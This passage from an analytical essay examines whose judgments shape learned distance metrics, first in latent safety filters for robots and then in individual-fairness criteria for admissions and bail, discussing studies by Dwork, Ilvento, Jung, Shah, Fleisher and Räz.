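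They tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that appeared only in the camera image. The first design uses the latent states of an ordinary world model, and its overlap was about 96%. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training, and its overlap was about 95%. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone, and its overlap was about 45%.

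The filters they then built could make finer decisions than one per cell. Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| Representation | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
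| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without any filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared to 7% with the separate encoder.

The ordinary world model barely represented the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. In that model, the typical distance between the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated hazardous scenes. As in the cracked vase example, a relevant feature was missing, but here nobody had decided to leave it out. The model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do well without representing the block.

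The omission also didn't show up in the average. All three filters met the target of about 2% because most hazards were walls. If the block were a person, the filter on the ordinary world model would miss about one in seven pushes that endangered the person and still meet its target.

Stricter targets made the differences between designs larger. With the ordinary world model, the filter refused 4% of safe actions when it was allowed to accept 20% of hazards, and 67% when it was allowed to accept only 0.2%. With the separate encoder, the same change raised refusals from 4% to 28%. A better representation reduces the number of safe actions refused, but someone must still decide how many are worth giving up to prevent one collision, which is the kind of question Rudner thought scientists could not avoid. These results come from one maze and one world model, so other robots may show smaller differences.

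### Whose judgments shape a learned distance

Several groups influence a latent safety filter, often without meeting. The people who collect the training data decide which situations the world model can represent. If a team records only Skittles bags, its filter will still treat M&M's in some way, even though the team made no decision about them.

The annotators decide what counts as a failure and, in AnySafe, in what respect two images count as alike. In simulations, a program often applies a labelling rule the researchers wrote, such as "the ball touched a wall". Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could label the images instead. The judgment would then come from whoever trained and prompted that model.

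In AnySafe, the user chooses the photograph, but whoever calibrates the filter chooses which pairs count as similar and the share of them, α, that the filter may miss. Most tests in the sweeping experiment used an α of 0.1, and a stricter value of 0.01 kept the chocolates farther from the forbidden area. A user who saw only the photograph would not know which value was in use.

An annotator's judgment can conflict with the user's. The annotator might label a picture safe because nothing has spilled, while the user minds that the robot has crushed the bag. The classifier learns to apply the annotator's standard. A regulator can read the braking assumption in a car's following-distance formula, but the user can't read a neural network's weights to find out how it treats crushed bags.

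### Harms that nobody can write down

Defenders of learned representations can answer that a readable formula doesn't help if it describes the wrong thing. Nobody has a usable formula for spilling, and a rule such as "keep the bag below 20 cm" would forbid many safe lifts and allow some bad ones. But people recognise a spill at once, and a filter trained on 1,300 labelled recordings prevented most of the spills in Nakamura and colleagues' tests. The same approach could cover overflowing coffee or dishes falling from a cupboard.

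This argument is strong for harms that are easy to see and demonstrate. Engineers can collect examples by spilling 150 bags of sweets, but not by injuring 150 people. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that predicting them requires some unsafe training data. Simulation could supply examples of injuries, but someone would have to write the simulator's rules for when a person is hurt.

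The robot's sensors must also record some sign of the harm. Mootz and colleagues point out that a separate encoder can recover information that a world model discards, but not information that was missing from the observation. For example, a glass of hydrochloric acid may look the same as a glass of water in a photograph, and more labels won't help an encoder tell them apart from the picture alone.

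Where the harm is visible, learned distances let people express judgments that they could not put into a formula. Those judgments, given as labels, made a large difference in the experiments. The AnySafe car needed a projector trained on labelled pairs before its distances were useful, and the best representation in the maze was the one trained only on safety labels.

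## Who decides what counts as similar

In the robot experiments, researchers chose the people who supplied the labels, and those labels settled what counted as a spill or a match. Research on discrimination by automated systems has treated the choice of distance as an open moral question from the start. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly. They write the requirement as

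D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are people, M(x) is the probability distribution over outcomes that the system gives to x, and D is a distance between two such distributions. The distance d measures how different x and y are for the task. Researchers call d a metric, although Dwork and colleagues require only that it is non-negative, symmetric and zero between a person and themselves.

If the only outcomes are admission and rejection, and D is total variation distance, D is the difference between the two people's chances of admission. If the distance between the people is 0.3, their chances may differ by up to 30 percentage points.

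Under the proposal, a company or university may choose whichever system suits it best among those that satisfy the condition, but it doesn't choose the metric d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

### Two metrics for one university

Suppose Parker, Riley and Quinn apply to a university, and only Quinn could not afford test preparation. One metric defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their test scores divided by 500. A second metric does the same calculation after adding 150 points to the scores of applicants who had no access to preparation.

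| Applicant | Test score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Parker | 1400 | 1400 |
| Quinn | 1250 | 1400 |
| Riley | 1250 | 1250 |

By test scores, Quinn is at distance 0 from Riley and 0.3 from Parker. By adjusted scores, Quinn is at distance 0 from Parker and 0.3 from Riley. The two metrics give opposite verdicts on two admissions policies:

| Policy | Parker's chance | Quinn's chance | Riley's chance | Test-score metric | Adjusted metric |
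|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow test scores | 80% | 50% | 50% | Fair | Unfair to Quinn |
| Follow adjusted scores | 80% | 80% | 50% | Unfair to Riley | Fair |

Both metrics are defensible. The first gives equal weight to equal results. The second follows the view, which Dwork and colleagues attribute to some supporters of affirmative action, that people with less access to resources may have undeveloped potential that their results don't show. Research could estimate how many points test preparation adds, but it couldn't determine whether a university should reward results or potential.

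If the university tried to satisfy both metrics, it would have to give Quinn the same chance as both Riley and Parker, so all three chances would be equal. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measures such compromises by the largest change to anyone's score. If the chances are now 80%, 65% and 50%, the university can satisfy either metric alone by moving nobody's chance more than 7.5 percentage points, but satisfying both requires a move of 15. Shah proves that for n people, satisfying every candidate metric can require a change up to n − 1 times as large as the largest required by any one metric alone. The ratio is lower when every permitted gap is reasonably large. If each gap is at least 10 percentage points, for example, the ratio can't exceed 9, however many people apply.

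### Asking one arbiter

Some metrics already exist. Lenders use credit scores, and universities combine grades with test results. For other tasks, someone has to build one.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes learning the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar cases without having to explain how. The method asks the arbiter whether applicant a is more like b or c, which is fairly easy to judge, and for the distance between two applicants as a number, which is hard. It therefore asks for as few numbers as possible.

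It works by comparing everyone with a representative person r. The learned distance is

d_r(x, y) = | d(r, x) − d(r, y) |

By the triangle inequality, this learned distance is never more than the true distance. An underestimate is safe in that a system that satisfies it also satisfies the true distance, but it can be much too strict. If two applicants are each 0.4 from the representative r, their learned distance is 0, while their true distance could be as much as 0.8. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest of the resulting distances for each pair.

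For 1,000 applicants and one representative, the method needs roughly 10,000 easy comparisons and perhaps a few dozen numbers from the arbiter. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take about 28 hours.

The main results assume one arbiter, or several who all agree, and that nobody's answers change. A second version allows small errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Neither version covers two honest arbiters who disagree about Quinn. Tversky's experiments suggest that even one arbiter may have no consistent metric.

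### Asking many people

Three research teams have asked groups of people about real defendants, using records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts: Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*; Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*; and Shah, in two studies. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa where the researchers calculated it. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

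| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 people who had served on juries | The same 200 defendants, one at a time | Bail decisions varied widely | The paper doesn't explain |
| Jung and colleagues | 43 undergraduates | 50 pairs of defendants each | No overall figure, but standards varied widely | Each demand counted by the share of judges who made it |
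| Shah, similarity | 10 people for each of two racial groups of defendants | 500 pairs per group | 0.55 and 0.51 | Majority vote |
| Shah, acceptable gaps | 30 Black and 30 White respondents | 200 pairs each | 0.40 and 0.43 | One median for each panel |

Wang and colleagues asked former jurors how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years and whether the defendant should get bail. Jurors with the same view of the risk often made different decisions. Among defendants they considered likely to reoffend, they granted bail to 43% on average, but one juror granted it to none and another to 96%. They seem to have differed over whether it was worse to release someone who would reoffend or to detain someone who wouldn't, as in Rudner's argument about inductive risk.

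The researchers then inferred a metric from the risk ratings, treating defendants with similar ratings as similar. The learned metrics matched new ratings better than plain Euclidean distance. But participants earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, and lost money for each that didn't. This gave them a reason to predict defendants' behavior accurately, which is a different task from judging who deserves equal treatment.

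Jung and colleagues asked more directly about fairness. Their students saw two defendants' records, including race, and said whether a system should treat the two equally. The researchers then trained a separate system to follow each student's demands. Among students who made about 16 demands each, the systems' error rates differed by almost 8 percentage points, so the kind of demand mattered as well as the number. The students were not people whom COMPAS affects, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

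When the researchers pooled all 1,432 demands, they allowed the system to violate some of them. Their framework penalizes each violation by its size multiplied by the share of judges who made the demand. If the system gives two defendants chances that differ by 20 percentage points, the penalty is 0.186 if 40 of 43 judges wanted equal treatment, and 0.014 if three did. A system with a limit on its total penalty will therefore tend to violate the demands of small minorities first, even if those judges know something the others don't.

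Shah separated the question of who is similar from the question of how large a difference in scores is acceptable. The typical acceptable gap was 0.039 for the Black panel and 0.063 for the White panel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers varied too much within each panel for this to establish a difference between the two populations. Still, when Shah trained systems with the panels' limits instead of 0.10 for everyone, the share of pairs that broke the panels' limits fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

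### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher makes four objections to individual fairness and argues that it can't serve as a definition of fairness.

Treating similar people similarly can still be unfair. A university that rejects every applicant does this, and so does a court that raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. One reply is that these decisions are unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues repeat a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who said that the police had hit him unjustly but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Fleisher answers that the rejected applicants could reasonably call their treatment unfair, and that a notion of fairness that counts it as fair is of little use for making AI more ethical.

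The objection succeeds against individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but it is weaker against individual fairness as one requirement among several. Similarly, a constant classifier is perfectly robust, but this doesn't show that robustness is worthless. Dwork and colleagues already note that treating everyone identically satisfies their condition, and they rely on the institution's own goals to rule out useless systems.

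Those goals won't always help, though. In one of Shah's tests, shrinking every risk score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size removed all the observed violations. Every defendant stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that detained everyone above that line would have made the same decisions as before.

**A metric can learn its judges' biases.** Averaging many judgments reduces random errors but not shared ones. If 100 judges make independent errors of about 0.2, their average will be off by about 0.02. But if they all overstate a distance by 0.1 because of a shared prejudice, the average will also be 0.1 too high. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel is unbiased.

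Fleisher recommends checking the results against group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, such as how likely innocent people in each group are to be labelled dangerous. Jung and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that following a student's demands more closely tended to go with a smaller gap in false alarms between Black and White defendants, but the link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. So the students' judgments may have helped with the best-known disparity but done little about others. Comparing groups would reveal gaps that recruiting more students with the same outlook would miss.

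Someone has to make moral judgments before choosing a similarity metric. Fleisher compares two universities whose systems both use race to predict which applicants will succeed. One system favours White applicants because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other gives Black applicants extra points because the admissions test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation. Each system satisfies individual fairness under some metric, so individual fairness can't be used to determine which is acceptable.

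This is correct, and it is the general argument that safety distances are value-laden, applied to people. Dwork and colleagues could accept most of it, since they ask society to agree on the metric. Fleisher grants that the condition can still help people collect moral judgments and apply them consistently. In the university example, the test-score metric doesn't justify using test scores, but once the university has adopted it, Riley can use it to challenge a policy that favours Quinn.

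**Some values may have no common measure.** Fleisher imagines an admissions committee that can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from Alice, the ideal applicant, then their distances must be equal both before and after the retake. But the retake moves Claire closer to Alice and leaves Bridget where she was, so the distances can't be equal both times.

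The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exact equality. Claire's distance from Alice might be 0.21 before the retake and 0.19 afterwards, while Bridget's is 0.20. If the committee can't distinguish differences below 0.02, it will behave just as Fleisher describes, and the distances are still consistent. Ilvento's version allows for this because it includes comparisons that are too close to call.

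The answer fails if the committee notices every 20-point gain by Claire but still can't choose between her and Bridget after three such gains. Claire would have moved by at least 0.06, which is too far to have stayed within 0.02 of Bridget throughout. Real committees may well behave like this. They could still agree on a metric, as engineers do when they stipulate a weight, but they couldn't claim to have discovered the correct exchange rate between charity and science, because another committee could choose a different rate without making a mistake.

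### Gerrymandering the metric

Whoever chooses the features and the metric can make the condition meaningless. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves this with features detailed enough to distinguish every person from every other, such as fingerprints or a full DNA sequence, and the metric

d(x, y) = 0 if x and y are the same person, and 1 otherwise

Individual fairness requires that two people's chances of any outcome differ by no more than the distance between them. If a metric puts every two people at distance 1, every possible system counts as individually fair, including one that rejects everybody from a particular town, because chances can't differ by more than 1. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance 0 forces the system to treat everyone identically.

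Nobody is likely to propose the first metric openly, but Räz points out that other metrics have a similar effect if they give enough weight to features that set individuals apart. Suppose a designer records 200 small details about each applicant and lets each difference add 0.005 to the distance. Each difference looks negligible, but two people who differ in all 200 details are at distance 1, so the university may treat them as differently as it likes.

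Räz also shows that someone can harm a group without changing the metric. Suppose a system's scores satisfy the condition, and an official lowers all scores between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above 0.5. No gap between two people's scores has grown, so the condition still holds. But if two groups have equal shares of members above 0.5, the one with more members between 0.4 and 0.5 loses more on average. A similar change can rank better applicants below worse ones within a range of scores. These changes harm one group more than another only when the groups' scores have different distributions, and a check on group averages could reveal the harm.

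### Publishing the metric or doing without one

Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be "public and open to discussion and continual refinement". This is a good defence against the crudest gerrymandering, because anyone who read Räz's first metric would see that it protects nobody. Outsiders with access to a system's outcomes could also use the published metric to look for violations. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) describes the approach as appealing partly because it separates legal and ethical questions from training the system, which lets lawyers and campaigners debate the metric without knowing how the training works.

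Publication helps less when the metric is hard to interpret. Few people would notice the combined effect of 200 small details. A learned metric may be a table of weights whose meaning depends on what each column records. In the tests that compared training methods, Shah replaced two of the features that annotators had seen, the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's sex, with two COMPAS scores. Shah says the weights therefore no longer have the meaning that came from the annotators' judgments. If a court published only the weights, readers would not see that the features had changed.

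Jung and colleagues' method doesn't need a consistent metric. Their judges make separate demands about pairs of people, and these demands may conflict and need not obey the triangle inequality. The judges can also demand that one person do at least as well as another, which a symmetric distance can't express. Nobody has to produce an overall ranking or an exchange rate, so the method avoids the setting of Arrow's theorem and much of Fleisher's worry about Bridget and Claire.

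If one judge wants Ann treated like Ben and another wants Ben treated like Cal, a system that meets both demands exactly must treat Ann like Cal, even if both judges would object. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) suggests that methods without an explicit metric can be seen as learning one and enforcing it at the same time. Someone also has to choose which pairs to ask about, how to weight the judges and how many violations to allow. These choices are easier to explain to the public than a table of weights, but they still determine whose demands the system meets.

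### Comparing the deciders

The same people rarely have the technical knowledge, the most at stake and a duty to explain themselves.

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to lose | Can outsiders see and contest the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works and where it fails | Sales, time and reputation | Only if the developers publish it |
| Annotators | How particular cases look to them | Very little once they have been paid | Only with access to the labels and instructions |
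| Standards bodies | Technical evidence and industry practice | Credibility, and sometimes their members' profits | Often, though outsiders may have no vote |
| Users | Their own needs and surroundings | Convenience, money and sometimes safety | Rarely, because their settings are usually private |
| Affected people | What a mistake would do to their lives | Possibly their freedom, health or property | Only if someone records and publishes their views |

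Developers know best what a system can measure, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much each difference should matter. Jung and colleagues doubt that researchers alone should define fairness, and cite evidence that many people who build these systems are out of touch with the institutions that use them. A strict metric also burdens developers directly, through lower accuracy or slower work, while much of the harm from a lax one falls on other people.

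Annotators have less commercial interest, but they may have no connection to the outcome. Although the former jurors in Wang and colleagues' study had courtroom experience, none of their answers affected a real defendant. Instructions and pay, such as the bonus for accurate predictions, also shape what annotators do, so the developer partly decides what counts as similar even when someone else supplies the labels.

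A standards body can publish its choice and apply it to every company. If it set specific numbers, which IEEE 2846 doesn't, critics could challenge them, but companies with a direct interest could dominate the committee that chose them.

Dwork and colleagues consider letting users choose from a menu of metrics, each of which protects certain attributes. They warn that other data can reveal an attribute the user wanted to hide. For example, someone who asks an advertiser to ignore race may not realise that an address reveals it. The user may also not be the person at risk, as when a court uses COMPAS and the defendant goes to jail. Similarly, the delivery robot's short cut helps its customer but damages the neighbour's vegetables.

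Affected people have the strongest claim to a say, because they know how a mistake would harm them and can't easily escape its effects. But their interests differ. A bail decision affects defendants, who may be locked up needlessly, and anyone a released defendant might attack. These groups have reason to want different thresholds, so whoever chooses the members of a panel can influence which threshold it picks.

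Giving each community its own metric doesn't remove the conflict. Shah points out that if people are compared only within their own community, a system could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. Preventing that requires a rule for comparing people across communities, and Shah describes choosing that rule as a further moral decision.

Dividing the choice among several groups may be better than giving all of it to one. Affected people can say which differences matter and how large a gap they would accept, even if they can't write a formula. Shah's respondents judged gaps between two risk scores without knowing how to build the system that produced the scores. Developers can then report what the system can measure and what trade-offs each proposed limit would involve, and a public body can publish the result and hear objections. Because agreement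 was as low as 0.40 on one panel, that body would also have to explain how it handled the views of people who were outvoted.
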